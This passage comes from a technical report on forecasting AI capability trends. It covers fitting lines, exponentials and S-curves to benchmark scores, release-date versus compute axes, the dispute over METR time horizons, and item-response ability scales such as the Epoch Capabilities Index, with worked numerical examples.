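Zhang and colleagues then fitted the boundaries to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many newer models scored above it. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated mathematics boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of these gains may come from training models of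 the same size on more data, and so with more compute.

The four stable boundaries give only limited support for extrapolation. Most of the periods lasted three months, and the researchers compared periods only at levels of compute that both covered, so they did not test whether the curves extend to larger training runs. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous skill. Exploit writing might behave like mathematics, since a developer can check automatically whether an exploit works and reward the model for it. If so, an upper limit based on compute could be out of date within months, even if nobody trained a larger model.

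### What a release date can hide

Release dates are inexact because a developer can give access to a model in stages. Its staff can use the model before release, and outside testers sometimes do too, as AISI did with Claude Mythos Preview. The developer may then open the model to selected customers before offering it to everyone. A dataset that gives one "release date" per model may use different stages for different models.

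If every model waits equally long between completion and release, the slope of the trend is still correct, but the projected dates are for release rather than completion. If the wait grows, the trend looks flatter than it is. Suppose scores rise by 40 points in 18 months and developers start holding models back three months longer. The best released model will score almost seven points lower than it would have without the extra wait.

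A model can also improve after its release. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, but it didn't come with a new model release. On a chart with one point per release, plotting this result at the original date would make the skill appear too early, and leaving it out would hide a large gain. Epoch AI lists the checkpoint as a separate model, which avoids both errors if the forecaster dates it from when testers received it. A compute axis wouldn't solve the problem unless Anthropic disclosed how much further training the checkpoint had received.

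### A worked example: compute growth slows by half

Suppose the best score on a new test suite is 10%. The past trend is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, and it would take the score to 50% in 18 months and 90% in 36. Now suppose compute growth slows from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold (√5), which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's internal forecast could mean a milder slowdown, with data center capacity growing about 2.5-fold a year to 2027, down from threefold in 2023–2025.

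The date-based projection still gives 36 months, because it doesn't include compute. Adjusting it requires assuming a value for s, the share of progress due to compute. If everything else continues as before, halving compute growth multiplies the rate of progress in logits by 1 − s/2. Logits are the scale on which this logistic curve is a straight line.

This example assumes that compute accounts for half of progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the ability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year on a scale built from 38 benchmarks. Better algorithms would have added about 0.30 units a year with compute held fixed, which leaves 46% of the progress for compute. That share is very uncertain, because their range for the fixed-compute gain, 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, implies a share anywhere from about 10% to 80%.

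| Share of progress due to compute | Score after 36 months | Months to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (same as the date-based projection) | 90% | 36 |
| 10% | 88% | 38 |
| 50% | 75% | 48 |
| 80% | 61% | 60 |
| 100% | 50% | 72 |

If compute accounts for half of the progress, the score reaches 90% a year later than the date-based trend predicts. A forecaster who fits past frontier scores against the logarithm of compute will get 72 months. Compute and algorithms improved together, so this forecaster attributes all of the progress to compute. Using the slope within a single model family causes the opposite error because it leaves out better algorithms. That method gives 144 months if compute's true share is one half.

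Whitfill and colleagues argue that the 100% row is close to the truth. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute, so slower compute growth eventually slows algorithmic progress by the same proportion. When they also allowed for growing research staff, halving compute growth reduced the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. Based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, they project that models will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than 2029, the date on the simple trend. For 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach harder milestones later, so more of the wait falls after the slowdown.

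*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives their argument some support. It attributes 88% of its estimated gains in training efficiency (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of compute. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues use a company's total research compute, including experiments, rather than the compute of one training run. The two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Whitfill and colleagues' model doesn't account for AI systems speeding up research enough to overcome a shortage of compute. If that happened, even the 36-month projection could be too late.

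### Matching the axis to the question

Release date is a suitable horizontal axis for predicting when models will reach a given score, provided that the forecaster expects investment and compute to keep growing, and algorithms to keep improving, at their past pace. The forecaster should use the date of general availability if the concern is misuse by the public, and the date of first internal use if the concern is misuse by staff or theft of the model.

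Scaled training compute suits questions about what a particular training run could produce or what models above a regulatory compute threshold could do. The forecaster should fit the trend within one model family or to a recent upper boundary, and keep post-training methods and run-time budgets comparable. If the question is about timing but compute growth is likely to change, the forecaster should start with the date-based trend and adjust it for a stated range of compute shares.

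## Fitting a line, an exponential or an S-curve to a few scores

A forecaster can fit a curve to scores plotted against release date to estimate when they will reach a threshold. In the AISI example earlier, two scores were not enough to distinguish a line from an exponential or a logistic curve. Four scores help less than one might expect, because the curves differ most after the data ends.

### The three curves

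Write y for the score and t for the months since the first score. The curves are:

Line: y = a + bt

Exponential: y = f + A·e^(kt)

Logistic: y = f + (c − f)/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The line gains b points every month. The exponential's height above its floor, f, doubles every ln 2/k months. The logistic rises from the floor f to the ceiling c, and its steepness depends on k. It rises fastest at its inflection point, on date m, when it is halfway between floor and ceiling.

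The floor is the score of a model that lacks the skill. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%. On exploit-writing tasks the floor is close to zero, since a model is very unlikely to guess a working exploit.

A logistic turns into a straight line if the forecaster transforms the scores:

ln((y − f)/(c − y)) = k(t − m)

When the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, the left side is the ordinary logit. For an exponential, ln(y − f) does the same job. Ordinary least squares can therefore fit all three curves:

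1. Choose the floor and, for a logistic, the ceiling.
2. Transform each score into z (for the straight line, z is just the score).
3. Calculate the slope, Σ(t − t̄)(z − z̄)/Σ(t − t̄)², where t̄ and z̄ are averages. The fitted line passes through the point (t̄, z̄).
4. Convert the fitted values back into scores and compare them with the data.
5. Solve for the date on which the curve reaches the threshold. A logistic has no such date if the threshold is at or above its ceiling.

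### Four scores and four forecasts

Suppose the record scores on a 40-task suite are 5%, 9%, 16% and 27% at months 0, 6, 12 and 18, and the threshold is 80%. (The series is invented, and smoother than real scores would be.)

For a logistic with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, the logits are −2.94, −2.31, −1.66 and −0.99. Their average is −1.98, and the average month is 9. The slope formula has a numerator of 19.5 and a denominator of 180, so the slope is 0.108 per month, and the line starts at −2.95 in month 0. A score of 80% has a logit of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The curve reaches 80% after (1.39 + 2.95)/0.108, or about 40 months.

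| Curve | Largest miss on the four scores | Month 24 | Month 36 | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.9 points | 33% | 47% | Month 63 |
| Exponential | 0.5 points | 48% | 149% | Month 29 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 0.1 points | 41% | 72% | Month 40 |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 0.6 points | 37% | 53% | Never |

The forecasts range from 11 months after the last score to never, yet every curve passes within two points of all four scores. Even the worst fit, the line, accounts for 96% of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.96). Sampling error is much larger than two points. If a model solves each task either always or never, the standard error of its pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 40 tasks, that is about 6 points at a score of 16% and 7 points at 27%.

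The exponential may describe low scores well, but it passes 100% in month 32, so it is a poor way to predict when a model will reach 80%.

### Why early scores cannot fix the ceiling

Well before the inflection point, the exponential term in the logistic's denominator is much larger than 1. With a floor of zero, the formula is then approximately

y ≈ c·e^(−km)·e^(kt)

This is an exponential, and the ceiling appears only in the product c·e^(−km). Doubling the ceiling and delaying the inflection point by ln 2/k months leaves the product unchanged, so both curves fit the early scores equally well.

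As scores approach half the ceiling, the logistic starts to fall below the exponential. Adjusting the steepness, k, can still offset most of the difference when the curves are fitted. In the example, k is 0.122 for the 60% ceiling, 0.108 for the 100% ceiling and 0.094 for the exponential, which is equivalent to a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling.

The logistic curve with a 60% ceiling has its inflection point in month 20, and the one with a 100% ceiling has it in month 27, so all four scores precede both. In month 18 the two curves differ by less than half a point. A new score in month 24 would do little to distinguish them, because they are then four points apart and the standard error is nearly 8. By month 36 the gap is about 20 points, enough to tell them apart, but the higher curve is then only four months from the threshold.

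Estimating the ceiling as part of the fit doesn't solve the problem. A least-squares fit to these four scores gives a ceiling of about 125%, which is impossible. If the last score had been 25% instead of 27%, the fitted ceiling would be about 56%, and the curve would never reach the threshold. That two-point change is less than a third of the standard error.

### Getting the ceiling from the tasks

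Evaluators can learn more about the ceiling by checking the tasks that no model has solved for missing files, wrong reference answers and scoring scripts that reject correct solutions. If two of the 40 tasks turn out to be impossible, the ceiling is 95% and the logistic reaches 80% in month 42. If six are impossible, the ceiling is 85% and the logistic reaches 80% in month 50.

An audit establishes how well a perfect model could score. Progress could still stall at 60% because the remaining tasks need a skill that developers don't know how to train. Neither the audit nor the early scores can rule out such a stall, so it needs a separate forecast with its own stated reasons.

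### Binomial likelihood and repeated attempts

Least squares on logits can't use a score of 0%, which has no logit. It also gives every score equal weight. The sampling variance of a logit is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)), so a score of 27% carries about four times as much information as a score of 5%. Maximizing the binomial likelihood deals with both problems. The forecaster chooses the k and m that maximize

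Σ [x·ln p + (n − x)·ln(1 − p)]

where n is the number of tasks, x is the number the model passed, p is the curve's value on the model's release date, and the sum runs over all models.

In the example this still gives month 40, but the forecaster can now also calculate the uncertainty. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the crossing date runs from about month 28 to past month 100. This interval assumes that the curve is logistic and the ceiling is 100%, so it leaves out any uncertainty about either.

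Repeated attempts at the same task tend to give the same result, so running 40 tasks ten times each provides less information than 400 independent results would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's data, in which models usually attempt each software task several times. They found that 83% of the sets of attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

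If any two attempts at the same task have correlation ρ, r attempts carry as much information as r/(1 + (r − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten attempts count as about 1.8. A beta-binomial likelihood accounts for this correlation by letting a model's chance of success vary from task to task around the fitted value. A simple alternative is to use the number of tasks as the sample size, however many times the model tried each one.

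### Reporting several curves

More data doesn't necessarily settle the choice of curve. METR (2026) tried eleven alternatives to the logistic it uses to relate a model's success rate to task length. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.5. METR also tested the curves by hiding a group of similar tasks and predicting the model's success on them. A logistic with the same steepness for every model was the most accurate, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each model had mostly added noise.

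Four scores are too few for a useful test of this kind. A better report of the invented example would give the date for each plausible curve, from month 29 to month 63, and say that the score might never reach 80%. Forecasters can attach probabilities to the curves, but they should tell readers that these come from their own views about AI progress.

### Few frontier scores, with shared errors

A frontier series leaves out many of the models that evaluators test, because it includes only those that set records. In the METR data that an early 2026 study used, only 15 of the 28 models set records, and those 15 span almost seven years. They include two versions each of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and two versions of the same model presumably share much of their training. The 15 models therefore provide less evidence about the trend than 15 unrelated models would.

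Frontier models also take the same tests, so a few unusual tasks can affect several scores at once. METR's 2025 frontier results depended on 14 tasks of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* warns against drawing large conclusions from them. METR found that excluding publicly available tasks lowers its result for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. A handful of machine learning research tasks account for almost all of the difference.

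The frontier rule also means the scores aren't independent, since a record set by luck excludes later models that don't beat it. Because records can't fall, almost any rising curve will have a high R².

Bootstrapping takes some of this into account. For a trend, the procedure is:

1. Draw tasks at random from the suite, with replacement, until the new suite is as large as the original.
2. Rescore every model on that same draw of tasks.
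3. Draw models at random, with replacement, and apply the frontier rule again.
4. Refit the curve and record the crossing date.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of dates, along with the share of fits that never cross.

If the suite contains families of similar tasks, the forecaster should resample families first. METR resamples families, then tasks, then attempts, separately for each model. This works for estimating the uncertainty in one model's result. For a trend, the forecaster should use the same resampled families and tasks for every model, because a suite that happens to be easy raises all their scores.

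Resampling models with replacement is crude when there are only four. The newest model is missing from 32% of samples, and about a third of samples contain at most two different models, so a curve with two free parameters fits their scores perfectly. Refitting the curve with each model left out in turn is easier to interpret.

Shared errors tend to affect the level of a trend more than its slope. In METR's tests, the human times that define task length are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how those times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move the models' results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If results double every four months, that error would shift the date when the trend crosses a threshold by about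 five months, even if the slope is correct.

### Confidence bands and prediction intervals

A confidence band shows where the fitted trend could plausibly lie. A prediction interval shows where one new model's measured score could plausibly fall. It is wider because it also accounts for that model's sampling error and the scatter of models around the trend.

In the example, the logistic curve with a 100% ceiling passes through 41% in month 24. Under the binomial fit, the 95% confidence band for that month runs from about 21% to 66%. Adding the sampling error of a new 40-task result widens the range to 18% to 70%, without allowing for differences between models. A new score of 68% would therefore be outside the confidence band but could still be consistent with the trend.

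The right interval depends on the policy. If a developer must act when any single model reaches 80%, the forecaster should simulate the scores of individual future models and record when the first one reaches 80%. This will usually happen before the trend line reaches 80%, because some models score above the trend.

### Automatic projections on TakeOverBench

TakeOverBench is a public website that fits curves to tests of nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, self-proliferation and the development of biological weapons. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two groups that campaign on AI risk, launched it. The site uses only record scores, fitting a logistic curve to tests with a maximum score and an exponential to measures without a maximum. It then makes each projection start at the latest record.

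Starting the projection from the latest record score makes it look continuous, but any chance error in that score affects every later point. If the 27% in the invented series had come out one standard error higher, at 34%, a logistic starting from that last score would reach 80% three months earlier, even with the same slope.

In spring 2026 several of the site's records were old. Its record on RepliBench, a test of skills a model would need to copy itself, was 68%, set by Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13 months earlier. A record can last that long because no newer model has beaten it or because nobody has published a newer result, and these explanations have opposite implications for the trend. The site also still listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the record holder on METR's test, although METR had added the stronger Opus 4.6 in February.

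### The dispute over METR's time horizons

A pass rate can't go above 100%, so it must level off eventually. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has no upper limit, so fitting an S-curve to time horizons means predicting that capability itself will level off.

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve directly to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. METR had claimed that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

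The logistic's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so their typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes, with an interval of 81 to 411. The difference between the two fits is small compared with that uncertainty.

The comparison also depends on the measure of error. Ge and colleagues minimized errors in minutes, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, had the most influence on the fit. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of ten counts equally for an old model and a new one. The inflection date and the recent horizons imply a ceiling of roughly 3.5 hours. A logistic with that ceiling gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute, while METR measured about five minutes. That miss is small in minutes but very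 large on a logarithmic scale. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair because the curves minimize different errors. They say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

METR says a logistic fits poorly because growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that when a logistic is fitted to the left side of the curve, small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Lowering the last score in the invented series by two points had this effect.

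Later results contradicted the June 2025 inflection. In December 2025, METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This was above the implied ceiling, but the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes was too wide to rule the ceiling out. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

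METR had meanwhile revised its tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase among the models it re-estimated. Raising the 3.5-hour ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.4 hours, which is less than half of Opus 4.6's estimate and almost exactly at the bottom of its interval. The single logistic was very probably wrong within weeks of its publication. In May, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* used it as the main example of predicting a plateau too early, alongside official solar power forecasts that kept expecting growth to level off.

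Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that is T years old has a chance of x/(T + x) of ending within x more years. If AI's current growth began in 2019, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But the answer depends heavily on the starting date. METR's data shows faster growth since about 2024, and if that counts as a new trend, the chance is 50%.

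Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, with different predictions. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two parts, base ability and reasoning, each following its own logistic curve. On a logarithmic scale, the product's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. When one part levels off, the other can keep the total rising, so a series of S-curves can look like one long exponential. The fit put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The model predicts that progress would then plateau without another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

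This forecast and METR's exponential give similar values until about 3 July 2026, so results before then could do little to decide between them. Both were probably too low in the short run. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon in the revised data, doubling every 196 days (the long-run rate) gives about 7 hours by the release of Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours.

METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a suite has too few hard tasks, scores can appear to plateau while models keep improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some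 capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models were weaker at work that requires judgment.

That is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check. It doesn't rule out an S-curve with a much higher ceiling. The version of the paper for ICML, a machine learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still says that it doesn't offer a rigorous forecast. Defenders of the two-part model could attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough, which the model allows for. To make the plateau hypothesis testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and what time horizon AI models should not reach by a given date without one.

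## Turning pass rates into an unbounded ability score

A pass rate flattens as it approaches 100%, even if the models taking the test keep improving at the same speed. A forecaster can separate the models' progress from the test's limits by converting pass rates into an ability score with no maximum. Ability scores can also combine results from many tests, so a trend can continue after any one test saturates.

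### What a percentage point is worth

A model that improves from 50% to 60% cuts its failures by a fifth, while one that improves from 89% to 99% cuts them by nine-tenths. Both gain ten points, but the second gain probably took a much larger improvement in skill. On the logit scale, the first gain is 0.4 and the second is 2.5.

Logits have no upper or lower limit, and a pass rate of 50% has a logit of zero. But the transformation adds no information to the pass rate. On a 40-task suite, going from 38 solved tasks to 39 adds 0.7 logits, about as much as going from 20 to 27. A forecaster who plots the logits of a nearly saturated test will therefore see changes that mostly reflect luck on a few tasks.

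Logits from different tests also can't be compared. A logit of 1 is a pass rate of 73%, which indicates much less ability on a beginner's test than on an expert's.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

Educational testers faced the same problem with students who sit different exams. Their solution was item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks together. A common version uses one formula for the chance of success:

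P = 1/(1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here a is the test-taker's ability, d is the difficulty of the task, and k is the slope. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The slope determines how quickly that chance changes as ability moves away from difficulty. Taking the logit of both sides gives

logit(P) = k(a − d), so a = d + logit(P)/k

If there is only one test, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a model's ability is the logit of its pass rate. With more tests, the formula puts all the models on one scale.

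Suppose three successive models take an easy test and a hard test of 40 tasks each. (The scores are invented.)

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 35 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1.95 |
| Model 3 | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 3.89 |

Set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and both slopes to 1. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. Model 1 passes half the easy test, so its ability is 0. Model 2 passes 87.5%, which has a logit of 1.95, so its ability is 1.95.
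2. Model 2 passes 12.5% of the hard test, a logit of −1.95. The hard test's difficulty is therefore 1.95 + 1.95, or 3.89 before rounding.
3. Model 3 passes half the hard test, so its ability equals that difficulty, 3.89.

The two steps are equal on the combined scale, whereas the easy test alone would show gains of 37.5 points and then 12.5 points, as if progress were slowing. The extreme scores are consistent with the combined scale, since the formula predicts that Model 3 would solve 39.2 easy tasks on average and Model 1 would solve 0.8 hard ones.

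In 2026, Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar partly because both scored close to the maximum on many of the cyber benchmarks that people first used to compare them. Newer benchmarks with room for higher scores, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap between them.

### Why tests need models in common

Model 2 links the two tests in the example because it took both. If each model had taken only one test, the hard test could be assigned any difficulty, and Model 3's estimated ability would shift with it. The forecaster would have two separate scales and couldn't measure progress between them.

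Linking the tests through a single model also makes the estimates fragile. If Model 2 had solved six hard tasks instead of five, the hard test's estimated difficulty would fall by 0.2, and so would the estimated ability of every later model that took only that test. The standard error of the difficulty is about 0.7, more than a third of the step between models. Linking the tests through four such models would halve that error. Models that score near 0% or 100% on either test add little precision.

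One linking model is enough only if the forecaster already knows the slopes. To estimate the hard test's slope as well, the forecaster needs at least two models with mid-range scores on both tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues used this method to build a long series of ability scores, which became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and common sense. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the method depends heavily on overlap between the benchmarks used to test different models. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

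Item response theory normally uses the result on each question. Ho and colleagues instead treated each benchmark as one item and used its average score, because many developers don't publish results by question. This let them include many more benchmarks, but it makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. The test scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or double them all and halve every slope. They therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores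 2.65.

The frontier grew by an estimated 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so a year's progress was about as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks, 95% of the growth rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period mattered more than the choice of benchmarks, because adding the sparse data from before 2023 to the main estimate lowers it to 0.42.

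The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale because most models score near zero on them. Their estimated difficulty is therefore uncertain and probably too high. Cybench, the only hacking benchmark in the set, had mostly low scores at the time.

Epoch AI has since changed the fitting method and the units. Its *Methodology* says the index now uses a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, after adjusting for each benchmark's floor and ceiling. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, 0.55 of the old units is roughly 13 to 16 points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet the conversion uses.

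Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, which tests unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Two models five points apart in ability would get clearly different scores on ARC-AGI and similar ones on WeirdML.

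Small gaps between models' scores mean little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, with an interval of 146.6 to 152.6. That interval is as wide as the gain from about five months of frontier progress.

Anthropic maintains its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that its scores can't be compared with Epoch AI's, because few models and tests link the internal data to the public data. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, scored 162.0, with a 95% interval of 158.2 to 169.0. The interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it, probably because few tests are hard enough to show what the model can't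 do.

### Principal components and Elo ratings

Principal component analysis is another way to reduce many benchmark scores to one number. The forecaster makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum is called the first principal component, or PC-1. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding by Ruan and colleagues that PC-1 explains about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

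PC-1 saturates along with its component benchmarks, because a weighted sum of bounded scores is also bounded. In the invented example, averaging the two tests with equal weights gives the three models 25%, 50% and 75%. If two more models followed, each 1.95 units of ability above the last, their expected averages would be about 94% and 99%. Four equal steps in ability would therefore appear as gains of 25, 25, 19 and 5 points. Standard PCA also needs a score for every model on every test, whereas item response theory can work with missing scores.

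Chatbot Arena, a public website, takes a different approach. Users see answers from two models and choose the one they prefer, and the site turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. The chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. This has the same form as the item response formula, with an opponent in place of a test. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

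Elo ratings have no ceiling and don't require anyone to run benchmarks, but they have meaning only relative to the other models in the pool. Pimpale and colleagues suggest reading a forecast rating as the rating a future model would have against today's models. The votes behind the ratings also measure what users like in a chat, which may have little to do with writing exploits. Across the models Pimpale and colleagues studied, Elo and PC-1 agreed fairly well (R² = 0.74), leaving about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

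| Measure | What it needs | Has a ceiling? | Main weakness for dangerous skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item response score | Overlapping benchmark scores | No | Depends on the choice of benchmarks and curve |
| PC-1 | A complete table of scores | Yes | Flattens as benchmarks saturate |
| Elo | Many human votes | No | Reflects users' preferences |

### The two-step forecast

A policy threshold usually refers to a dangerous capability test, so the forecaster has to convert ability back into a pass rate. Pimpale and colleagues do this in two steps:

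1. Fit a straight line to the ability of frontier models over time: a = a₀ + gt, where g is the growth per year.
2. Fit a logistic curve to pass rates on the dangerous test as a function of ability, then read off the pass rate for each projected ability.

They fit the line only to frontier models but fit the logistic curve to all models, assuming that ability and pass rate have the same relationship in frontier and non-frontier models. Non-frontier models can therefore help determine the curve even though they never set a record.

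Putting the line into the item response formula gives

P(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(a₀ + gt − d)))

This is a logistic curve in time, the same shape that a forecaster could fit directly to the dangerous test's scores. The two-step method's only advantage is that it uses more data. It estimates the growth rate from dozens of benchmarks and uses the dangerous test's scores only to estimate that test's difficulty and slope.

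The time needed to reach a target pass rate is the distance in logits divided by the product of the slope k and the frontier's yearly ECI gain g. Suppose the best model passes 27% of a dangerous capability test, the threshold is 80%, and the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year. The distance from 27% to 80% is 2.4 logits. With a slope of 0.1, frontier models gain 1.5 logits a year and reach the threshold in 19 months. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 they reach it in 9 months, and with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 they reach it in 24 months.

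Uncertainty about general progress matters less here. Varying the growth rate in proportion to Ho and colleagues' 95% interval changes the 19-month estimate to between 16 and 23 months. Testers could better narrow the forecast by running several older and weaker models on the dangerous capability test, which would help determine its slope.

Pimpale and colleagues applied the method to Cybench, predicting Elo from release date and then pass rate from Elo. They used Elo because almost all frontier models had ratings, although PC-1 had done slightly better in their backtests. For January 2026, they projected a pass rate of 55% with their simple agent software and 66% with the best available. Their central estimate for reaching 90% with the best software was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029, but by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the challenges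 that Anthropic ran.

### The objection that ability has no natural unit

Reading a straight line on a chart of ability as steady progress, or an upward bend as acceleration, assumes that one unit of ability is the same amount of skill everywhere on the scale. Critics argue that nothing in the data establishes this. Physical theory supports the degrees on a thermometer, whereas benchmark scores mainly show which models are better, not by how much.

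The objection has a simple mathematical form. Define h = eᵃ and H = eᵈ. The item response formula then becomes

P = hᵏ/(hᵏ + Hᵏ)

Every predicted score is unchanged, but if a rises by 0.55 a year, h grows by 73% a year. The same progress is therefore linear on one scale and exponential on the other. This also happens in practice. When the ECI launched, five points on it roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

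Slopes create a related problem. The three-model example assumed that both tests had a slope of 1. Other slopes for the hard test give different histories:

| Slope of the hard test | Gain from Model 1 to Model 2 | Gain from Model 2 to Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 3.89 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.97 |

In the three versions, progress doubles, stays steady or halves. All three reproduce the four mid-range scores exactly, so only Model 1's zero and Model 3's perfect score can distinguish them. Those two results are less than twice as likely with a slope of 1 as with either alternative.

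A large dataset contains more information about slopes, but using that information requires assuming a shape for the curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two fitted about equally well (R² of 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the line), but they convert the same gain in pass rate into different gains in ability. Going from 85% to 95% counts three times as much as going from 50% to 60% on the logistic, but the same amount on the line.

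The supply of benchmarks may also affect the trend. In Ho and colleagues' fit, frontier growth almost doubles around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. More than half of their benchmarks date from that month or later. Many of these newer benchmarks test coding or multi-step reasoning, which were also strengths of the reasoning models released later in 2024. The faster growth could be due to better models or to benchmarks that were unusually good at showing those models' strengths.

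Epoch AI says the scale is linear in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. This explains how to read the scale but doesn't answer the objection, because the linearity comes from the choice of curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers better evidence, since it found a speed-up in several of four capability measures. If different methods all show a speed-up, the shape of one curve is less likely to be the cause. But measures that share models, types of task or newer tests can all be distorted in the same way, and Epoch AI notes that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

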